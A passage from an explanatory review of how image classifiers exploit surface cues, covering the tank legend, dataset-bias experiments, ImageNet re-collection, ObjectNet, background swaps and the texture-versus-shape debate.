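Minsky's version does not settle whether this happened. In a recorded interview in 2011, he placed the experiment at "one of our research institutions" and gave no name or date. A man who heard him tell the story at MIT in about 1997 remembers him saying the results were classified. That agrees with Kanal, but Kanal's foreword had been in print for several years by then.

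### Could the Philco system have used brightness?

Branwen also argues that the Philco system was safe from the problem. He states this as fact in his introduction, but later says only that he cannot see how the system could have relied on overall brightness. The photographs appear to have been taken from too low an altitude for clouds to be in view, and in similar lighting. His main argument is based on a filter called a Laplacian, which the team used in converting each photograph to pure black and white. He quotes a 1962 project report's statement that the filter "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

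In its common form, the filter multiplies each point's value by four and subtracts the values of the points above, below, left and right. The invented values below run from dark to bright.

| Part of the picture | Centre | Four neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly bright spot | 60 | 50, 50, 50, 40 | 240 − 190 = 50 |
| The same spot with 30 added everywhere | 90 | 80, 80, 80, 70 | 360 − 310 = 50 |
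| The same spot with every value doubled | 120 | 100, 100, 100, 80 | 480 − 380 = 100 |
| Even ground under cloud | 60 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 240 − 240 = 0 |
| Even ground beside a shadow | 60 | 60, 60, 60, 20 | 240 − 200 = 40 |

Adding 30 everywhere does not change the filter's output, because the filter adds four times 30 at the centre and subtracts 30 for each of the four neighbours. A network that received only the filtered picture therefore could not measure a uniform brightening.

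Doubling every value raises the contrast and doubles the filter's result. If the team turned a point black whenever the result exceeded 75, the same point would be white in the first photograph and black in the high-contrast one. High-contrast photographs would have more black points, so a classifier could sort the photographs by counting those points. A cut-off at zero would avoid this, since doubling a number doesn't change its sign. Contrast matters for Minsky's version because developing a film for longer raises its contrast as well as changing how dark it looks.

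Uniform ground gives 0 under cloud, but the edge of a shadow gives 40 in sunshine. Any cut-off between 0 and 40 would therefore leave shadow outlines in a sunny photograph that a cloudy one lacks. In the version by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the network detected shadows.

The filter therefore answers Fredkin's suggestion as he put it, that the network was comparing a bright picture with a dim one, but it does not rule out a network that tells sunny days from cloudy ones. To rule that out, the team would have needed similar light in both sets of photographs, and Branwen says only that the light looks similar.

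### Cases with better evidence

In the same interview, Minsky described a mistake he had spotted himself. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to look at pages of music and separate chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that the scores in one set had a single whole note in a bottom corner, while those in the other had four quarter notes. The friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right.

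In this case, Minsky saw the data and spoke to the person who ran the experiment. But he was recalling it decades later, hesitated over whether the corner was the left or the right one, and did not say how his friend confirmed the guess. Covering that corner on every page would have been a good test, as when Pfungst blocked the horse's view of the questioner.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, reported a mistake in one of his own projects. His team wanted a classifier for 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Each class was therefore photographed on its own day, as the tanks were in the story. Bubbles in the alcohol looked different from day to day, so they also differed between classes. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an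 image estimated to have influenced the network's answer, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

In a 2017 competition to identify fish from photographs taken on fishing boats, networks could predict the species from the boat. Gidi Shperber, who took part, found that a network solved the task almost immediately but failed on the competition's own validation pictures. That separate set was enough to reveal the problem.

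A popular story about huskies and wolves comes from an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier. Evgeniy Nikolaychuk wrote in 2017 that a network meant to separate dogs from wolves had learned to look for snow and grass. Branwen traced the story to a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, who "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to test whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of the classifier's answers. Almost all of them did, and they then trusted the classifier much less. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can rely on snow and that people can discover this, but it does not show how often classifiers come to rely on snow by accident.

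Within about a year, people were retelling a deliberately constructed example as an accident. They turned the thought experiment about cows and camels into a real experiment just as quickly. Neither case proves that Fredkin's question was also changed in the retelling, but they make that part of Branwen's history easier to believe.

### How much the story exaggerates

Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded from the tank story that a network must share the size, architecture and even the socialisation of a human brain to generalise as people do. The story doesn't support this, since photographing the wood with and without tanks on both the sunny and the cloudy day would have removed the cue. Their better argument is that networks that agree on every training case can differ completely on new ones. This argument doesn't depend on the tanks, and it anticipates later research on underspecification.

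Branwen, writing mainly in 2017, thinks people should stop telling the story. He considers it very unlikely that a modern convolutional network would learn to rely on overall brightness. Developers usually standardise the brightness of their pictures and train on artificially lightened and darkened copies. The network's small filters also favour edges, and many projects start from a network already trained on ImageNet's million or so varied photographs. He cites a test by Henderson and Rothe in which blocking out the treads of a tank in a photograph impaired a convolutional network's recognition of it, while blocking out the sky did not.

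These are good reasons to doubt that the tank story would repeat exactly. They do not apply to Dietterich's bubbles, which remain when someone lightens the picture and have clear edges that the filters can detect.

Branwen argues more broadly that skewed data rarely makes a network useless. A classifier tested on a new collection of photographs usually loses accuracy but still does much better than guessing, as the wildlife classifier of Beery and colleagues did. The tank story exaggerates in this respect, because its network drops from perfect accuracy to chance. Documented failures in medical imaging suggest that a smaller drop can still do serious harm.

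He also argues that if the problem were common, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need a made-up story from fifty years ago. This puts too much weight on the lack of reported examples. If a network that relies on a shortcut passes the usual test, nobody has a reason to look for the shortcut. Dietterich's team found theirs only because they made a saliency map.

People usually defend the story on the grounds that it teaches students to be careful. Dietterich, who knew it well, wrote that he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book", and added that the story might be apocryphal. He drew more practical advice from his own case, which was to always randomise the order of the photographs, even if you don't know what you are controlling for.

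## What did high scores on collections of photographs prove?

Networks with several trained layers had their first lasting success in reading handwritten digits. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories began training convolutional networks to do this in the late 1980s. By 1998 they reported that a commercial system built around one was reading several million bank cheques a day. In his lecture slides *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) gave the record error rate on unaltered MNIST digits as 0.62%, set by a convolutional network. A support vector machine (SVM), the main rival type of classifier in those years, misread 1.40%.

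These scores are good evidence that the networks could read digits, because each image contains little besides a digit centred on a blank background. There are no colours or shadows that could correlate with the right answer. But a photograph of a cow also contains grass and sky, and we can't infer from success with digits which of the three a network would use to label the photograph.

### Painted toys

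LeCun's next collection, NORB, used solid objects and made shape the only reliable cue. LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, used 50 toys, ten each of four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. They painted every toy the same green and photographed it from 324 directions under six lighting arrangements, using two cameras side by side. They converted the pictures to grey and scaled the toys to a common size, because otherwise most of the aeroplanes would have been bigger than most of the human figures. For the harder tests, they pasted the toys onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so the background gave no information about the category.

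The networks trained on five toys of each kind and had to classify the other five. The tests with textured or cluttered backgrounds also included pictures with no toy in the centre, which the networks had to reject.

| What the pictures contained | Cameras | Convolutional network's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Centred toy, plain background | 2 | 6.6% |
| Plain background, with position, size and brightness varied | 2 | 7.1% |
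| The same variation on a random textured background | 2 | 10.6% |
| The same variation amid clutter, with a second toy near the edge | 2 | 16.7% |
| The same clutter | 1 | 39.9% |

The low error rates on plain backgrounds are less impressive than they look. Guessing would be wrong at least 80% of the time, but a method that simply found the training picture with the most similar pixels was wrong on only 18.4% of the centred toys. LeCun and colleagues warned that this version of the test was unrealistically easy for such methods, partly because the same six lighting arrangements appeared in training and testing.

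The cluttered pictures are a better test. The network still got 83% of them right with images from two cameras, probably because the slight difference between the views helped it find the toy's outline. It got 60% right with only one view, which is all an ordinary photograph has.

NORB showed that a convolutional network could learn to classify objects by shape when it had no other useful cue. It could not show that a network would do so with ordinary photographs, where another cue, such as the grass behind a cow, may predict the label more often than shape does.

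### A deliberately weak model and Caltech-101

In the same years, the standard test for recognising objects in ordinary photographs was Caltech-101, a collection of 9,144 pictures in 101 categories, plus one for backgrounds. Guessing would get less than 1% right, so researchers considered scores above about 40% substantial progress. By 2006 the best systems exceeded 60%.

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, tested whether a high score required recognising objects. They built a model they expected to be bad at recognising them. It imitated only the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex, where cells respond to edges and stripes at particular places and angles. The model had 96 filters for such patterns and a simple classifier that weighed their outputs. Nothing in it was designed to cope with changes in an object's position,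 angle or size.

The model got 61% of the photographs right after training on 15 examples per category, and 67% with 30. It matched or beat five leading systems. So either neuroscientists had overlooked a good model of object recognition, or the test was poor.

To find out which, Pinto and colleagues made a test that looked much easier. It had only two categories, cars and planes, rendered from a few three-dimensional computer models so that they could vary each object's position, size and orientation in controlled steps. The model did well when these barely changed, but with even modest variation its accuracy fell towards 50%, which is chance. Too little training doesn't explain the drop, because at one level of variation, increasing the number of training pictures per category from 100 to 1,530 added only 2.7 percentage points.

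Caltech-101 had not exposed this weakness because its photographers had chosen how to frame each object, and because the backgrounds differed from one category to the next. The experiment proves that a model could score 60% on Caltech-101 without being able to recognise objects in varied positions, so such a score was no evidence of that ability. It doesn't prove that the five leading systems relied on the same regularities in the photographs, since Pinto and colleagues ran the test with cars and planes only on their own model.

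The test may also have held back better methods, because anyone choosing a research direction by Caltech-101 scores would have dropped convolutional networks trained only on labelled pictures. According to LeCun, such a network got 20% right with 30 examples per category, less than a third of the weak model's score. He said the score was low because these networks need more labelled examples. The same type of network had coped with changes of viewpoint and lighting on NORB, where it had thousands of training pictures per category.

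Pinto and colleagues recommended running a deliberately inadequate model on every new test to measure how much of the score comes from trivial regularities. Their own model got 24% right on the 257 categories of the larger Caltech-256 collection. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach* reports that the model also matched or beat purpose-built systems on a wide range of standard face collections.

### Naming the collection

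If two collections were both fair samples of the visual world, it should be hard to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained an SVM on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 well-known collections to identify which collection a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

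Some differences between collections are harmless, since one may be mostly city streets and another mostly single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the pictures in five collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing, because the cars differed too. For example, Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, while ImageNet had many racing cars.

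The game shows that collections have dataset bias, meaning recognisable patterns in their pictures, but a classifier trained to find cars might not rely on those patterns. Torralba and Efros therefore also trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. The table gives some of their results as average precision, which is higher when the classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one would score about 5.

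| Trained on | Tested on SUN09 | Tested on PASCAL | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 |

Across all six collections in the experiment, the average score fell from 53.4 on a classifier's own collection to 27.5 on the others. Some collections are harder than others, so it is fairer to compare classifiers on the same pictures. The classifier trained on ImageNet did slightly better on PASCAL than the one trained on PASCAL. On SUN09, which contains whole scenes, it scored less than half as high as the classifier trained on SUN09. The Caltech-101 classifier was nearly perfect on its own collection and close to random on SUN09.

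The classifiers were SVMs using hand-designed features, not neural networks, so the results are better evidence about the photographs than about what a network would learn from them. Also, not every loss of performance is evidence of a shortcut. Torralba and Efros point out that if a collection defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable method will learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

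They also noted that nearly every photograph of a boat contains water, so a "lazy classifier" can find boats by looking for water. To fix this, they suggested adding many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. The cow example later illustrated the same problem.

### The same game with neural networks

Researchers spent the next decade building much larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of naming the collection a picture came from, using three of these newer ones: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. They trained a convolutional network on a million pictures from each collection. It named the source of new pictures correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Even a network with only about 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

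As a control, Liu and He drew several "collections" at random from a single source. A network could only tell these apart by memorising which picture belonged where, and this soon became impossible as they added pictures. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new pictures. Liu and He also found that features learned by naming collections helped somewhat with recognising objects, and concluded that the network had learned something about the content of the pictures.

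Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suggest that a network can identify which collection a picture came from by traces of resizing, rather than by what the picture shows. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and a network needs them all at one size. Shrinking a large picture leaves slightly different traces in the pixels from shrinking a small one. They found that networks could still tell the collections apart when computer-generated patterns without any objects replaced the photographs. They also point out that 20 human experts averaged only 45.4% in Liu and He's test, when people should have done better if the collections differed mainly in what the pictures showed.

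To measure differences in content alone, they used DINOv2, a network trained to give similar descriptions to differently cropped and resized versions of a picture. A program sorted its descriptions of the collections' pictures into as many groups as there were collections, without using any information about where each picture came from. The groups matched the collections only slightly better than chance.

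The experiment with patterns is convincing evidence that traces of resizing are enough for a high score. The sorting experiment is weaker evidence that the collections hardly differ in content. A program that sorts photographs into three groups will separate them by their largest differences, such as whether they show people or landscapes. If one collection had 40% landscapes and another 30%, the groups would barely match the collections, even though their content differed. The experts also scored above chance, at 45.4%, so they could see some difference.

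Dataset bias in large web collections is therefore probably smaller than the 84.7% score suggests, though not zero. Liu and He's test was meant to measure bias in what the pictures show, but their network had learned a cue unrelated to that content.

### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet was much larger than Caltech-101, and its competition used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet. The competition allowed five guesses per picture. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which was not a neural network. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

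The three researchers who built AlexNet claimed less for it than others later claimed for its successors. Their main conclusion was that a large, deep network could set records on a hard test after training on labelled pictures alone. They also offered some examples as signs of visual knowledge. The network recognised off-centre objects, and most of its wrong guesses were sensible, such as other kinds of cat for a leopard. These examples are evidence that it didn't rely on only the crudest surface cues, but it could still have used fur or scenery, which leopards share with other cats.

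By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors on the competition's test than a person who had practised it, and people began to speak of human-level performance. But the test had the usual limits of a held-out test set. Researchers had also compared hundreds of networks on the same pictures, and may have gradually fitted their designs to those pictures.

### Collecting ImageNet again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested the second worry by building a new test set as similar to the old one as they could. They took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, as the makers of ImageNet had. Paid workers then looked at grids of 48 pictures, with old test pictures mixed in for comparison, and selected the ones that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues recorded how often workers selected each picture and chose 10,000 new pictures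 that workers had selected about as often as the old ones.

Every network did worse on the new pictures, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Network | Original test | New test | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 (2016) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (2018), the best on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Random variation can't explain losses this large, because with 10,000 pictures it would shift a score by only about one point. Fitting to the old test is an unlikely explanation too. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so the advantage of later networks over earlier ones grew slightly. It should have shrunk if later networks had improved mainly by suiting the old pictures. The ranking of the networks also hardly changed.

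Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they chose the ten pictures per category that workers had selected most often, the average score rose to about two points above the original. This choice alone moved the average by 14 points, although every picture in both versions was correctly labelled. The best and worst networks they tested differed by the same amount, excluding AlexNet and a few others of similar accuracy.

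Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the loss to a statistical mistake in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each new picture, so luck affected how often they selected it. A picture selected by seven of ten workers might be one that 70% of all workers would select, or a worse one that got extra votes by luck. Flickr's unsorted photographs included more poor pictures than ImageNet did, so more of the new pictures with seven votes had got there by luck. The new test set was therefore harder than its vote counts indicated. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point loss remained unexplained.

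This gives considerable support to defenders of the ImageNet scores. The networks kept their rankings, and most of the drop in accuracy could be explained without faulting the networks, so they had not merely adapted to one set of 50,000 pictures.

This isn't evidence against shortcuts. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the original conditions exactly, so they would have reproduced the surface cues too. If cows stood on grass in the Flickr photographs of 2010, they stood on grass in both test sets. The background rule from the invented case of the cows and camels would again have outscored the shape rule. Checking for surface cues that both sets share requires changing the conditions.

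### Household objects in odd positions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately varied objects' backgrounds, rotation and the camera angle. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. An app told each person which object to find, which of four rooms to put it in, how to turn it and from which of three angles to photograph it. The app chose these at random, so a frying pan might lie upside down in a bedroom. The researchers never showed the workers a picture of the object, to avoid steering them towards a typical example.

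ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 named only 29% of the objects correctly with its first guess. In a preliminary test, seven people scored around 95%. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet also scored higher on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores showed no sign of narrowing.

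One detail of the data collection fits this result well. Many workers who didn't own the object photographed a picture of it on a screen instead. Barbu and colleagues threw these photographs out, partly because they were very easy for networks to classify.

It is harder to say how much each change contributed to the loss. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between rotations and 15 points between camera angles. Barbu and colleagues calculated these figures by ranking the conditions from best to worst for each kind of object, then averaging across objects. This method produces a gap even if the room makes no difference, because accuracy varies by chance and the ranking always compares the highest score with the lowest. There were about 160 photographs of each object, or 40 per room, so chance alone could produce a gap of more than ten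 points. The figure for rooms is therefore weak evidence that the networks depended on the background.

The overall loss does not depend on this calculation, but it has other possible causes. People took the photographs with phones in dimly lit homes, and many show other objects as well. Borji (2020) found that cropping the photographs to the object recovered part of the loss, so some of the difficulty was in determining which object to name.

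Accuracy can fall even without such artificial conditions. The error rate of Beery and colleagues' wildlife classifier more than doubled at unfamiliar camera sites, although nobody had posed the animals, which were of the same kinds as those in training.

### Swapping the backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues isolated the effect of the background. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Because pasting makes a picture look odd, which could itself confuse a network, they compared two sets of pasted pictures, one with backgrounds from the object's own class and one with backgrounds from random classes. Accuracy was lower with the random backgrounds, and since both sets involved pasting, the difference must come from what the backgrounds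 showed.

Networks could also guess an object's class from the background alone much more often than chance. The background was therefore a surface cue in ImageNet, and networks trained on ImageNet used it.

In the most quoted result from this work, changing the background could make a network misclassify an object it had recognised up to 87.5% of the time. That figure comes from trying many backgrounds for each object and counting a failure if any of them caused an error, so it measures how often a harmful background exists. A typical new background does far less damage. Xiao and colleagues also found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally depended less on backgrounds, so progress on ImageNet had not come simply from better use of backgrounds.

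### Equal on ImageNet, forty points apart on ObjectNet

The gap on ObjectNet narrowed sharply in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. Radford and colleagues (2021) compared it with ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on the re-collected test set CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 64.3%, and on ObjectNet they scored 72.3% and 32.6%. A year later CoCa, a Google model trained on even more pictures and text, reached 82.7% on ObjectNet.

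These results weaken the argument from stable rankings. Recht and colleagues had compared networks trained on much the same photographs, and such networks may well rely on the same surface cues. CLIP, which had learned from different photographs, matched ResNet-101 on ImageNet, but their scores differed by 40 points on objects in unusual positions.

They also show that the losses of 2019 did not reflect a fixed limit of neural networks. It is less clear what CLIP had learned. It may have learned more about the shapes of objects, or its training pictures may have included enough upside-down pans and cluttered bedrooms that ObjectNet was no longer unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues (2022) compared several possible causes, including the use of captions and the size of the training set, and attributed most of CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training pictures. That favours the second explanation,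 but both could be true, because a pan's shape is a more reliable cue than the kitchen when the training pictures show pans in every room and at every angle.

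## Do networks trained on photographs rely on texture rather than shape?

A network that still recognises an object after its background is swapped could be relying on texture, such as fur, feathers or wood grain, rather than shape, because the swap leaves the object's surface unchanged. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether networks rely on texture in this way, and much of the argument is about how to measure it.

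### Pictures with filtered detail

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how convolutional networks could classify held-out photographs so well yet fail on adversarial examples, whose alterations people hardly notice. They suspected that the networks relied on surface regularities shared by the training and test photographs instead of learning what the objects were. To test this, they needed to change the regularities in a set of photographs while keeping the objects recognisable.

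Jo and Bengio filtered pictures using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves carry gradual changes of brightness, and fast ones carry fine detail. Deleting some of the waves and adding up the rest gives a filtered picture. Their first filter deleted all the fast waves, which blurred the pictures. Their second deleted each wave with a probability of 10%. They made this random selection only once, so every filtered picture lacked the same waves. This second filter left visible artefacts and sometimes distorted the colours.

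They then trained networks on one version of a collection and tested them on all three. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories.

| Trained on | Tested on ordinary pictures | Tested on blurred pictures | Tested on randomly filtered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Blurred pictures | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
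| Randomly filtered pictures | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on randomly filtered pictures misclassified 5.9% of such pictures and 34.2% of the blurred ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. The network trained on ordinary pictures also did badly on the blurred ones. The blurred pictures still had enough detail to classify most of them, since a network trained on blurred pictures misclassified only 7.1%. The network trained on ordinary pictures had therefore learned to depend on fine detail it didn't need. On photographs of house numbers, the largest gap was only 8 points, although Jo and Bengio had blurred these much more heavily.

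Adding layers hardly reduced the gap. A 92-layer network had the same largest gap, 28 points. For networks trained on ordinary pictures, increasing the number of layers from 92 to 200 reduced the gap from 20 points to 18.

Training on all three versions together nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio did not count this as understanding. They thought the network had more likely learned to tolerate these particular filters, and that another alteration might open a new gap. Their caution is sensible, but they did not try another alteration. Without such a test their claim is hard to refute, because they count failure as evidence of surface learning but do not count success after training as evidence against it.

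They also concluded that networks of this kind were not learning high-level concepts, which goes further than the results. Even in the worst case, the network classified 66% of the pictures correctly, when guessing would get 10%. They argued from example pictures that people could still recognise the filtered objects, but didn't test anyone. The experiment is good evidence that these networks relied heavily on fine detail, but it doesn't show which detail, because sharp outlines and surface textures both consist largely of fast waves.

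### Recognition from small patches

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge (2019) built networks that could use only local detail. They modified ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, so that each feature depended on a square patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in photographs 224 pixels wide. The resulting networks, called BagNets, score every patch for each category, average the scores over the whole picture and pick the category with the highest average. They do not use the patches' positions, so they have no information about how the parts of a large object are arranged.

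BagNets nevertheless do well on ImageNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) reports that, with five guesses per picture, the three sizes of BagNet were right on 70%, 80% and 86% of the test pictures. An unmodified ResNet-50 was right on 93%, and AlexNet in 2012 on about 85%.

Minsky and Papert's proof applies to BagNets, so no BagNet can judge whether a large figure is connected. Yet one BagNet roughly matched AlexNet on ImageNet. Like the deliberately weak model of Pinto and colleagues, BagNets are mainly evidence about the test, because they show that a network can get a high ImageNet score without combining parts into a whole.

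Some of the patches that help a BagNet recognise an object do not show the object. Brendel and Bethge found that a BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

Brendel and Bethge argued that ordinary networks work largely as BagNets do, because several of them made similar errors and responded similarly to changes in parts of a picture. Even if they are right, this would not prove that the networks rely on texture, because a 33-pixel patch can contain a whole eye or beak, which most people would call a shape.

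### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks rely on texture. They first had people and networks identify black silhouettes and line drawings, which have a shape but little or no texture. The networks did much worse than the people. But the networks had been trained only on photographs, so these images may have been too unfamiliar to them.

To get round this problem, Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. For manufactured things, it was often many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the experiment had classified correctly.

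They combined the pictures by style transfer, which uses a trained network to describe both of them. The description of the object picture records which features the network detects at each position, so it preserves the layout. The description of the texture picture records only how strongly features occur together across the whole picture, regardless of position. A program then adjusts a new picture step by step until it fits both descriptions. This gave 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin.

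People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told people there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images.

The test measures shape bias, the share of shape answers among the answers that name either the shape or the texture. If a viewer names the shape in 30 images, the texture in 50 and something else in the other 20, the shape bias is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

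| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People nearly always identified objects by shape, while all four networks identified them by texture more than half the time. ResNet-50 labelled an image of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant".

Labelling a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as "elephant" is not clearly a mistake. Elephant skin is part of the animal, unlike the grass that serves as a surface cue for cows, and a picture that combines it with a cat's outline has no correct label. The test therefore measures which of two cues a network relies on more, when both are normally good evidence. Texture becomes a poor cue when it is missing or misleading, as in a line drawing or a photograph of a felt toy elephant.

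### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the preference for texture is built into convolutional networks. They repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. They had made the test images with a different style-transfer method, so it is less likely that the network had merely got used to the method's effects.

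Local detail helped little in recognising the repainted pictures. Given five guesses per picture, the BagNet with the smallest patches got 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, but only 10% of repainted ones when it was trained and tested on those. ResNet-50 fell from 93% to 79% in the same comparison. So repainting removed much of the local evidence, and an ordinary network could learn to use larger structures when local detail wasn't enough.

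Geirhos and colleagues also claimed that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy, but their results do not support this well. The network trained only on repainted pictures named 60% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly with its first guess, compared with 76% for the usual ResNet-50. One network did improve, by about half a percentage point, after training on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary ones alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured its shape bias at 23%, almost the same as the usual network's. The repainted pictures may have helped simply by adding variety to the training data.

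The claim about robustness has more support. The network trained only on repainted pictures performed better than the usual one on almost every distortion tested, including noise, but worse on blurred pictures.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Katherine Hermann and two colleagues investigated why networks prefer texture. When they trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, the networks learned to classify them by shape at least as easily as by texture. For networks trained on ImageNet, changing the architecture had little effect on the preference, but changing how the training images were prepared had a large effect.

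Developers usually train networks on random crops of each photograph, enlarged to full size. A small crop may show plenty of fur but no outline of the animal. When Hermann and her colleagues used larger crops and added colour distortion, noise and blur, the resulting networks classified images by shape more often than by texture. They could also recover information about shape from the internal activations of networks that classified by texture, so those networks had detected the shape but made little use of it.

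### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that cue-conflict images cannot show what a network relies on. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two cues in a conflict without needing it in an ordinary photograph. They also found three faults in the test:

- The texture pictures contained more than texture. A crowd of chairs includes the legs and backs of chairs.
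- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole image, background included, but the shape took up only part of it. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all positions, so the texture had an advantage.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have led them to think of shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. Shuffling nine squares breaks up an object's overall outline, and shuffling 36 also breaks up the shapes of its smaller parts, which they called local shape.

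Twenty people and a dozen networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures into the same 16 categories. This time, people chose from a list of names instead of icons, and could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy as a share of the same person's or network's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Viewer | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
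| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With modern training, which uses longer schedules and more heavily altered pictures, the same architecture kept 62% without local shape. That agrees with Hermann's finding that training matters more than architecture. Some of the improvement may just come from familiarity with similar pictures, since modern training often cuts out or mixes parts of pictures, which resembles the shuffling in the test.

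The comparison between 80% and 28% is less reliable than it looks, because the two alterations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore lose more from the shuffling.

Shuffling also adds straight lines where the squares meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew similar lines on unshuffled pictures. With a grid of 64 squares, the lines alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, and shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the lines explain much of the network's loss, but not all of it. ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, still scored 91% with the lines but fell to 35% with shuffling, which is clearer evidence that the arrangement of small parts matters.

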